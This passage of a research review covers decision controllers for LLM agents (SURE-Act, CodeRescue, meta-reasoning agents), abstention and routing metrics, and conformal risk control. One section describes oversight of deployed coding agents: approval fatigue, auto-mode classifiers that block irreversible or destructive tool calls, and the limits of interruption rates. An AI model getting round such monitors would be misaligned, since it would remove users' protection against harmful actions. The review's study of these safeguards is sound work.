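SURE-Act includes a rule for returning control to the agent. When the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it withdraws before the third, and the agent finishes the task alone. Liu and colleagues tested the system with and without this rule, using Qwen3 agents of three sizes. ToolSandbox's score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, and falls to zero after a critical error. These are the changes relative to the unaided agent, in points out of 100:

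| Tasks and agent | Score, with the rule | 95% interval | Score, without the rule | Critical errors, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development families, 8B | +3.4 | −1.9 to 8.0 | −7.1 | +2.2 |
| 89 unseen families, 4B | +5.8 | −0.6 to 13.0 | −16.2 | +1.2 |
| 89 unseen families, 8B | +2.2 | −2.1 to 6.6 | −19.1 | +0.4 |
| 89 unseen families, 14B | +2.5 | – | – | – |

The average gains on unseen task families are all positive, but both available intervals include zero, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of task.

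Critical errors became more common in every test where the researchers reported them. The score rose because the agents completed more of their tasks, so a higher score does not mean safer behaviour. The control rules that lowered the score led to fewer critical errors. Raising η is the obvious remedy, but nobody has shown that it would make a running agent safer. The researchers varied it only in tests on stored outcomes, where doubling it made no clear difference to the utility of the chosen actions.

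### Why returning control mattered

Each training label measures the result of forcing one action and then letting the agent continue normally. Without the stopping rule, the controller overrode the agent at 93% of decision points on the development tasks, so the agent rarely continued normally and the predictions no longer described what would happen. With the rule, the controller overrode the agent at 23% of decision points.

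Even fewer interventions may be better. Liu and colleagues varied how many repeated proposals triggered the handover. On unseen families, the score rose by 3.6 points with two repeats, 2.3 with three and 0.4 with four, but fell by 0.7 with five. They had chosen three before running these tests. They had also predicted that a weaker agent would benefit less, but the smallest agent gained the most, so the rule does more than stop the controller from interfering with a capable agent.

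The evidence that the controller chooses well when it intervenes is weaker. SURE-Act raised the score by 2.8 points, while a simple schedule that intervened about as often but always forced the same kind of action raised it by 0.8 in the same test. The difference was 2.0 points (95% interval −0.4 to 4.4), and 1.4 in a repeat (−1.4 to 4.2). On the stored outcomes from unseen families, the controller did no better than always choosing the best single kind of action, and it identified the best action no better than chance.

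SURE-Act's controller also chose to ask the user a question at only 0.36% of decisions. The researchers tested it on 24 pairs of cases with a missing fact. In one version of each pair, a search would find the fact. In the other, only the user knew it, so the controller had to ask. The controller preferred to search in both versions of every pair. SURE-Act's results are therefore good evidence for limiting intervention, but weak evidence that a controller can learn when to ask.

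### Giving the agent the probabilities

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) leaves the choice of action to the agent but puts estimated probabilities in its prompt. The paper's simplest test has three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box or open one first to check it. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ. If the chances are 60%, 30% and 10% and γ is 0.8, committing immediately earns 0.60 on average, while checking the most likely boxes first earns 0.74.

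The study's rule is to commit when the best box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check that box. Qwen3-8B followed this rule in 23% of 100 problems when the prompt omitted the probabilities and in 94% when it included them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the rule's own 0.649. With its thinking mode off, it followed the rule only 20% of the time even with the probabilities. (The rule is not always optimal. If the chances are 60%, 20% and 20% and γ is 0.65, it checks, which is worth 0.56, when guessing is worth 0.60.)

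Real tasks rarely come with probabilities, so the method has to estimate them. One test used 1,000 factual questions that the agent could answer directly or after retrieving a document. Retrieving is better if γ times the chance of being right afterwards exceeds the chance of being right now. If a document would raise that chance from 25% to 60%, retrieving is better only if γ is above 0.42. The researchers rescaled the model's stated confidence using questions with known answers, which cut its calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Adding the rescaled confidence to the prompt raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. The average was 0.213 for always retrieving and 0.226 for never retrieving.

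The other experiment involved data files in an unknown format. The agent could check one feature of the format, such as the character that separates columns, or run its whole program and see whether it worked. A small classifier estimated the likely format from the file's name. These estimates raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without training, and from 0.259 to 0.268 when the agent also received reinforcement learning. The agent trained without the estimates always checked first, however large the penalty for checking, while the one trained with them adapted to the relative penalties of the two actions.

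The large improvement on the boxes and the small ones elsewhere fit the earlier finding that models handle bets with stated odds much better than they judge their own answers. Liu and colleagues adapted the method's decision rule to ToolSandbox, where SURE-Act scored 14.4 points higher than the adapted rule. But the adapted rule overrode the agent at every decision, and SURE-Act also did worse when it did this, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

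### Searching within a budget

A search agent that answers questions from several documents has another decision to make, because each lookup leaves less budget for the next. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, describe a controller that chooses between searching, breaking the question into parts and answering. It has strict limits on both tool calls and output tokens, from one call and 100 tokens up to three calls and 500. In outline, it picks the action with the highest value of

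$$\frac{\max(0,\ \text{progress}+\text{structure}-\text{budget penalty})}{\text{share of the budget}}.$$

A critic estimates the progress. The structure term covers signs such as a missing link between two facts or a search that keeps repeating itself. Suppose that searching has a progress estimate of 0.6, a penalty of 0.1 and a divisor of 1, while answering scores 0.4. Searching then scores 0.5, so the controller searches. When the budget is nearly gone and the penalty has grown to 0.4, searching scores 0.2 and the controller answers. The method's term for this score is "value of information", but the score comes from fixed coefficients and isn't a calculated expectation like Russell and Wefald's.

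The tests covered four question datasets, and any answer that exceeded either limit counted as a failure. F1 scores measured word overlap with the correct answer. With Qwen3-32B, the controller had the best F1 score in 7 of 16 combinations of dataset and budget, and tied for best in two more. It helped most when budgets were small. With larger budgets, a rival method, BATS, often did better. Results with Qwen3.5-122B were mixed.

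At the second-largest budget, Fang and colleagues' controller achieved an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the tree search it was built on. Removing the budget penalty from the controller's score lowered F1 to 0.38, and removing any other part lowered it to about 0.40. Gains over the tree search were roughly 15% to 40% in this comparison but 6% to 18% in another comparison in the same paper, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The controller also took 27% less time per question than the tree search because it skipped unhelpful steps.

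After the search, a second rule may correct the form of the answer, for instance by changing a "yes" that contradicts the evidence. It leaves the answer alone when the evidence is incomplete. On one dataset, the rule raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.56 at the largest budget, but it can't fix the answer if the search pursued the wrong lead.

### Retrying or escalating after code fails

Programming agents get unusually good information about their mistakes because they can run the code. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the error report to choose what happens after a cheap model's program fails. The cheap model can repair the program or start again with a new plan, or a stronger model can take over. Unlike the escalation threshold, which applies while a model is still writing, this choice comes after a definite failure.

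The researchers tried all three actions on thousands of failed programs and trained a small model, the router, to predict the cheapest one that would work. To fit a budget, the system lowers the router's score for each action by a penalty proportional to the action's cost. It sets this penalty using conformal risk control, which keeps the expected cost within the operator's limit but doesn't guarantee how many programs will work.

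With GPT-5.4-nano as the cheap model and GPT-5.4 as the strong one, the results on 360 failures were:

| Policy | Solved | Cost per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 27.5% | $1.24 |
| Always start again | 45.3% | $1.59 |
| Always escalate | 68.6% | $7.22 |
| CodeRescue, tight budget | 71.7% | $2.56 |
| CodeRescue, no budget limit | 81.7% | $5.51 |

On the tight budget, CodeRescue solved slightly more than constant escalation at 35% of the cost. A cascade that chose only between cheap recovery and escalation solved 63.6% at a similar cost. CodeRescue can beat constant escalation because the cheap model fixes some failures that the strong model doesn't. In the calibration and test data together, 28% of the failures were fixable only by the cheap model, 45% only by the strong model, and 27% by both.

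Those shares add up to 100%, so the data appear to leave out failures that no action could fix. About half of the original problems needed no recovery, and about 30% failed and stayed unsolved whatever the system tried. Measured over all failures, the 71.7% would therefore be about 29%, and constant escalation's 68.6% would be about 27%. An operator would pay for attempts on the unfixable cases too, because the system can't abstain. If the calibration set omits those cases, the cost guarantee doesn't cover them.

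The router also receives the name of the benchmark each problem came from. On one benchmark, BigCodeBench, the cheap model alone fixed most of the recoverable failures, so a router could do well by identifying the benchmark without diagnosing the error. With a different pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, there was less to gain from routing. Always repairing solved 76.0% of failures at $25.90 per thousand, the unrestricted router solved 79.5% at $34.90, and always escalating solved 82.1% at $168.20.

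Escalation may not require a second model. In *Escalate on Failure*, a preliminary report, Hudes (2026) let one local model try 225 programming exercises quickly, then switched it to reasoning mode if its code kept failing. The model solved 205 exercises with ten fast tries and 215 to 222 when it switched modes. Bringing in a second model for the last two tries solved 219 in each of two runs. Hudes chose when to switch using the same exercises, so the gain over fast tries may be somewhat inflated.

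### Separating direction from work

On long tasks, deciding what to do next becomes a substantial job. The Meta-Reasoning Agent, which Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gives that job to a controller and leaves the task itself to workers. A worker is either a single model call or a coding agent with tools. In each cycle the controller takes four steps:

1. It assesses the new results and rewrites a short account of progress.
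2. It proposes possible next jobs, without seeing the remaining budget, so that an expensive but promising idea can get on the list.
3. It judges which job is worth its cost.
4. It sends workers their instructions and the earlier results they need, or stops and submits a stored answer.

For example, if one step of a mathematical proof is doubtful, the controller might have a worker check that step before it requests a complete new attempt. The value in the third step is a model's estimate, not the result of a calculation. The controller's own calls count towards the budget.

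The main comparison was with a "direct control" agent that had the same workers but chose each action in one call, with the full history in front of it. ProgramBench, the longest task, asks agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. With 1,200 model calls allowed, the average shares of hidden tests passed were:

| Model | Developer's own coding agent | Direct control | Meta-Reasoning Agent |
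|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% (Codex) | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% (Claude Code) | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 46.9% | 48.7% |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent also led in all nine comparisons on proofs, visual puzzles and long chains of reasoning, with an average lead over direct control of 3.6 to 4.2 points on each of the three benchmarks. With only 400 calls on ProgramBench, however, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the separate controller and 62.7% without it. Deliberating about what to do uses up calls, which leaves too few for the work itself when the task is short.

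The Meta-Reasoning Agent's advantage may come partly from doing more work. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, it used nearly all of its allowance, while direct control stopped after about 18%. Extra calls alone don't seem to be enough, since direct control with Opus 4.8 went from 376 to 768 calls as the allowance grew and gained only 2.6 points. Dahal and colleagues changed the staged decisions, the short account and the access to memory together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

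The separate controller sometimes judged the work much better than the workers did. On proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence ranked correct proofs above incorrect ones 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. But the Meta-Reasoning Agent did worse than direct control on chess problems, where further checking seems to have led it to abandon correct answers.

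### How often deployed agents ask

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, and more than twice as often on complex tasks, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*.

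Claude's reasons for pausing differed from people's reasons for interrupting it. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that Claude paused to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21% and to clarify a vague request in 13%. People interrupted to supply missing technical context in 32% of cases and because the agent seemed slow or stuck in 17%. A well-timed question from Claude might have prevented some of the interruptions to supply context. The figures don't show how many of Claude's questions were necessary.

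New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, The Decoder reported. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for problems instead. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report republished by The Greek Courier, cautions that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the shift away from manual approval may be users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

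Asking the user to approve every action is also risky, because people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". On several subscription plans, Claude Code now relies on a classifier instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier checks each tool call and aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. The classifier's criteria resemble SURE-Act's distinction between reversible and irreversible actions, but the classifier vetoes actions and leaves the agent to choose the alternative.

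The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode, and that some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The first figure is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement. A low interruption rate is also only useful if the classifier still catches harmful actions, which the rate doesn't measure.

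## How are these controllers tested, and what can the tests miss?

Most of the scores that researchers use to compare controllers, like the interruption rate, count one kind of failure and leave out another. The choice of score can decide which controller wins. Suppose system A answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while system B answers 60 of them, gets 6 wrong and abstains on the rest. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, A wins 60 to 48. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, B wins 36 to 20.

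The two systems tie at a penalty of about 1.86. If they give the same answers to the 60 questions they share, A's other 40 answers include 26 right and 14 wrong, so 65% are right. Submitting those 40 gains points only if the confidence threshold is below 65%, and a penalty of 1.86 sets the threshold at 65%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) shows that, under any scoring rule of this kind, the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions affect a benchmark's ranking only through the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining are equally good. Choosing the points therefore also means choosing a particular tolerance for mistakes.

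### Scores that cover many thresholds

To avoid choosing one threshold, researchers often score a system over all of them. They rank its answers from most to least confident, then calculate the selective error if it submitted only the top answer, the top two, and so on. The risk–coverage curve plots these errors against coverage. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the area under the curve, or AURC, estimates the system's selective error when its coverage is chosen uniformly at random. AURC therefore gives the error at 5% coverage as much weight as the error at 95%, although few operators choose coverage at random.

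Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking. They propose averaging the wrong-submission rate instead, and call the result AUGRC. For ten answers with one mistake, the two scores are as follows (lower is better):

| Rank of the wrong answer by confidence | AURC | AUGRC |
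|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 6th | 0.065 | 0.05 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the mistake from first place to second improves AURC by 0.1, but moving it from fifth to sixth improves it by only 0.02. AUGRC improves by 0.01 for every place. AURC's extra weight on confident mistakes comes from dividing by a small number of answers and doesn't depend on how much harm the mistake does, though an operator who fears confident mistakes might still welcome it. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of them.

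AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. But AUROC ignores how many answers are wrong, so a model that is right half the time can get a higher AUROC than one that is right 95% of the time. For this reason, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends AURC over AUROC when the underlying models differ.

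A confidence score with a high AUROC over many questions may also be of little use to a controller that has to choose between several answers to the same question. The score may be high on easy questions and low on hard ones, yet fail to separate right from wrong answers to any single question. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which methods with good overall calibration often had this problem.

Regret is the number of points a system loses compared with the best decision it could have made. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the threshold is $t=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, answering earns $(1+\lambda)(p-t)$ on average, so a wrong decision loses $(1+\lambda)|p-t|$. In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues divide regret by $1+\lambda$, which keeps high penalties from dominating the results. With a penalty of $\lambda=9$, a system that answers when it has an 80% chance of being right has a regret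 of 1 point, or 0.1 after the division. Regret doesn't measure how useful a system is, since one that knows nothing and always abstains has zero regret.

Another approach averages the points over operators with different tolerances for mistakes. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, assume that these operators' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each operator accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence $s$ reaches their threshold. The average score is then

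$$U=\begin{cases}s & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points if the model was 50% confident in it, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%. On the short factual questions in SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy, calibration error and AURC, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral scored −1.26. Llama made more of its mistakes at close to 100% confidence.

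Spreading the thresholds evenly gives a tenth of the weight to penalties above 9 and makes the average penalty infinite, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the score. Wu and colleagues allow other weightings, and *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) reports separate scores for low, medium and high risk. The wording of the prompt can also change which model scores higher. Llama 3.3 scored far below Grok-3 Mini (−2.97 against −0.86) when each model gave one answer and its confidence, but above it (−0.25 against −0.50) when each listed three candidate answers with probabilities.

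Researchers plot accuracy against cost for systems that trade one for the other, and look for the cost–accuracy frontier, the options that no other option beats on one measure without being worse on the other. The frontier doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions or account for speed. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that two models with similar accuracy and cost took 262 and 32 seconds to respond.

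### What a fair comparison needs

The systems being compared should have the same total budget, including the controller's own computation and any discarded attempts. If a filter shows users 25 of 100 answers and each attempt takes 4,000 tokens, the system uses 16,000 tokens per answer shown. Chen and Li include rejected attempts in the compute they report for Tail-CRC, and *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building and testing routers, counts every call that splits up a task or combines the results.

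A controller should also beat the best fixed action. For a router, the best fixed action is to send every question to the best single model, which was GPT-5 in the part of LLMRouterBench that measures cost. The best routers raised accuracy by up to a relative 4% or matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several other routers did neither. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it used its own pool of models, so the results aren't directly comparable. For a system that can abstain, one fixed action is to abstain every time, which scores zero. For an agent's controller, it is to choose the same kind of action every time, which SURE-Act failed to beat on stored outcomes.

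How much a controller gains over always taking the same action depends on the mix of tasks. *ThinkJev* (2026) tests a gate that decides whether a model answers at once or thinks first. With Qwen3.5-27B, thinking raised accuracy from 60.7% to 85.5% on graduate-level science questions, but only from 85.0% to 86.4% on sorting bank customers' requests. A test would therefore favour always thinking if it had mostly science questions, and never thinking if it had mostly bank requests.

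Researchers also need to fix the thresholds before the test. LLMRouterBench's main accuracy figure uses each router's most accurate setting, chosen after the results are known, so a router can score higher partly by chance. LLMRouterBench also chooses the best single model in hindsight, which offsets some of this advantage. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) sets thresholds on calibration data alone and reports all 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit.

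Finally, the margin of error should reflect how many independent tasks the test contains. Suppose a test has 300 cases, made up of 30 tasks with 10 variants each, and results on variants of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula, which Cai and colleagues give for repeated samples, $K$ correlated results are worth

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten variants are therefore worth 1.8 tasks, and the whole test is worth about 55. For a system with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points instead of the 4.5 that 300 independent cases would give.

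When two systems are tested on the same questions, the margin of error should be calculated from the difference in their scores on each question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* does this by averaging each question's scores over two thresholds and then resampling whole questions 10,000 times. In the opening example, B beats A by 16 points at a penalty of 3. But if the systems agree on the questions they both answer, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −8 to 40, so a hundred questions aren't enough to show that B is better.

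### When future questions are different

A controller can pass a fair test and still fail later because the questions change. Chen and Li bound the damage for a limit α on wrong submissions. If calibration questions come from a source $P$ and future ones from a source $Q$, the expected wrong-submission rate is at most

$$\alpha+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. (Their proof uses a somewhat smaller distance, which this one bounds.) The reason is that a loss between 0 and 1 can't differ in its average by more than that distance. If one future question in ten is of an entirely new kind and the rest are like the calibration set, the distance is 0.1, and a limit of 6.5% becomes 16.5%. The bound has to allow for the possibility that the system answers every new question wrongly.

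Harder questions also force a system to abstain more often to meet a limit on selective error. Suppose a model is wrong on 24% of questions and the limit is 10%. Even a perfect filter, which rejects only wrong answers, must reject 15.6% of all answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%. If the model is wrong on 42%, the filter must reject 35.6%. Kotte shows that for an error rate μ above the limit α, the system must abstain on at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of questions. A threshold chosen on easier questions may reject far fewer.

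Kotte moved thresholds between datasets in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the limit. With the threshold fixed, the system exceeded the limit in 14 of them. One fix is to update the threshold as results come in. With a 10% limit, the system could raise the threshold by 0.009 after each wrong submission and lower it by 0.001 after any other outcome. The threshold then stays level only if wrong submissions average 10% of questions.

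In Kotte's tests, updating reduced the share of configurations over the limit from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but it didn't fix the 14 failed transfers at any of seven step sizes. These results are weak evidence about updating in general, because the method controls the wrong-submission rate, while Kotte's limit applies to selective error. The rule as printed also moves the threshold the wrong way. It lowers the threshold after a mistake, which lets more answers through.

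*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a harsher test, with 16 streams of medical and mathematics questions in deliberately unfavourable orders. A stream counted as a failure if any of ten runs broke the limit:

| Method | Streams that broke the limit | Streams with no answers at all |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 |
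| Fixed threshold | 14 | 0 |
| Updated threshold | 15 | 0 |

The new method kept every stream within the limit, but in nine of them it did so by refusing every question. Conformal risk control answered questions in seven streams and exceeded the limit in four. Keeping every stream within the limit is a stricter standard than conformal risk control is designed to meet, since its guarantee covers only the average. Real questions also rarely arrive in the worst possible order. The new method was tested only with a checker that reliably marks answers right or wrong, which many operators don't have.

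It may be safer to detect a change and recalibrate than to rely on automatic updates, though both detection and recalibration need new labels. Kotte also tried a monitor that receives the outcome of every question, including those on which the system abstained. It did not certify any of the 16 transfers, yet it allowed 65% to 97% of answers on streams where the limit was achievable. Each time Dong and colleagues recalibrated their stopping rules on the new benchmark, the rules again stayed within their limit.

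### Missing knowledge or an ambiguous question?

Even with a correct measure of uncertainty, a controller may not be able to choose the right action. Suppose a model names Merry Clayton in half of its samples for "Gimme Shelter" and Lisa Fischer in the other half. The model may lack information about who sang on the record, in which case the controller should have it look up the credits. Or the model may have both facts but not enough context to determine whether the user means the record or the tour, in which case the controller should have it request clarification.

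Cai and colleagues separate the two with the law of total variance. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and a hypothesis $H$ about the facts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_H[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,H)]+\mathrm{Var}_H(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,H]).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the facts are known, and the second is the uncertainty that better knowledge could remove. Let $y$ be 1 for Clayton and 0 for Fischer. If the model lacks the fact, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. If the question is ambiguous, the first is 0.25 and the second is 0. Both cases produce the same total and the same pattern of answers, so more samples would measure the total more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from each term.

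Dividing it requires an estimate at each reasoning step, and these estimates must stay reliable on new kinds of question. Cai and colleagues call this "the central unmet need". Accuracy scores don't help because they combine every source of error in one number.

An experiment can separate the causes of failure by changing one thing at a time, as Baan and colleagues did by supplying the intended reading of each question. Cai and colleagues propose a broader test that gives different remedies the same computing budget. If their diagnosis is right, computation aimed at the likely cause of a failure should help more than the same amount used elsewhere. They describe this test as a central experiment that still needs to be done.

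### Benchmarks of routing and abstention

Most routing benchmarks run every model on every question once, store the answers and costs, and then look up the result of each choice a router makes. LLMRouterBench has about 390,000 such results from 33 models on 21 datasets. Collecting them took about \$2,800 in fees and 1,000 hours of GPU time, but testing another router on them needs no new model runs. Stored results don't show what would happen if a router changed models halfway through a task. Live tests can show this, and *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) tests four open-source routers on three live benchmarks as well as one with stored results.

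Routers may also do well by learning little more than the subject of a question. With 20 small models in LLMRouterBench, the leading routers were about as accurate as a rule that picks the best model for each dataset. On the questions that at most three models got right, two of the leading routers were right only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time.

Abstention benchmarks differ in what they count as a good reason to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes questions that nobody could answer, like those in AbstentionBench, from answerable questions that the model being tested would get wrong. A benchmark can label the first kind once for every model, but the second kind changes with the model, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* calls it an open problem for benchmark design. A system that recognises false premises may still be poor at recognising which questions it would get wrong.

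Grading also introduces errors. According to *TIAR* (2026), the language model that grades AbstentionBench was 82.3% accurate against human labels, so small differences between systems may come from the grading. The number of errors can vary widely between judges. When *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* compared judges on 300 responses, gpt-oss-20b accepted a wrong answer or an abstention as correct only once, while the other judges did so 8 to 21 times.

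Some benchmarks combine two of the controller's decisions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests abstention with thinking switched on and off. Without retrieved documents, thinking significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and significantly increased it in none, though it can raise accuracy on answerable questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests when an agent should halt and what harm it would do by continuing. LLMRouterBench measures cost and model choice but not abstention.

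*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) appears to be the only 2026 test that puts compute, abstention and escalation under a common budget, and it is small. It used biology questions from LAB-Bench and found small, uncertain gains from choosing a model by the content of the question and from deferring after seeing a model's output. Escalating every question that the first model left unanswered produced seven more correct answers than Claude Haiku alone, but it went over the budget. Zellinger and colleagues combined the three decisions in their cascades in 2025, but they were testing their own method rather than building a benchmark for comparing methods.
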